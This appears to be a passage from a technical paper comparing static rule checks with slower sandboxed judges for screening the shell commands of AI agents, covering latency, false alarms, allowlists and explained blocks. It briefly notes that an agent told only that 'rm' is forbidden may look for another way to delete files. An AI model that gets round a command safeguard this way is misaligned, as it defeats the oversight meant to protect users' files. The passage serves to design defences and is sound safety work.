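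Static checks are fast enough to sort commands before a slower check runs. CARE's rules take about a third of a millisecond per command. Wu and colleagues' system typically takes 3.2 seconds to judge a command, plus about half a second for the sandbox if it allows the command, so checking 1,000 commands would take about an hour. If static rules settled 700 of them and only the other 300 went to this system, the wait would fall to less than 20 minutes, without anyone having to approve those 300 by hand.

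Sorting also makes false alarms less disruptive. Refusing all doubtful commands blocks legitimate work, but running them in an overlay delays each one by only a few seconds, so the filter's rules can be much stricter. Misses are as serious as before if permitted commands run directly on the real files. The allowlist should therefore contain only commands whose effects are well understood, and taking a snapshot first makes even those safer.

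A static check can also explain its decision by naming the rule, the line and the path that caused the alarm. This helps people correct bad rules, and it may help agents finish their work safely. In the tests of Wu and colleagues, agents safely completed 60.8% of the dangerous tasks when a system blocked commands and explained why, compared with 22.5% when YoloFS left them to repair the damage afterwards. The two systems differ in other ways, and the explanations were based on observed effects, so a static check may not achieve the same improvement. But an agent told only that `rm` is forbidden has a reason to look for another way to delete the files, and explaining that `STEAMROOT` may be empty would let it add a test for that instead.
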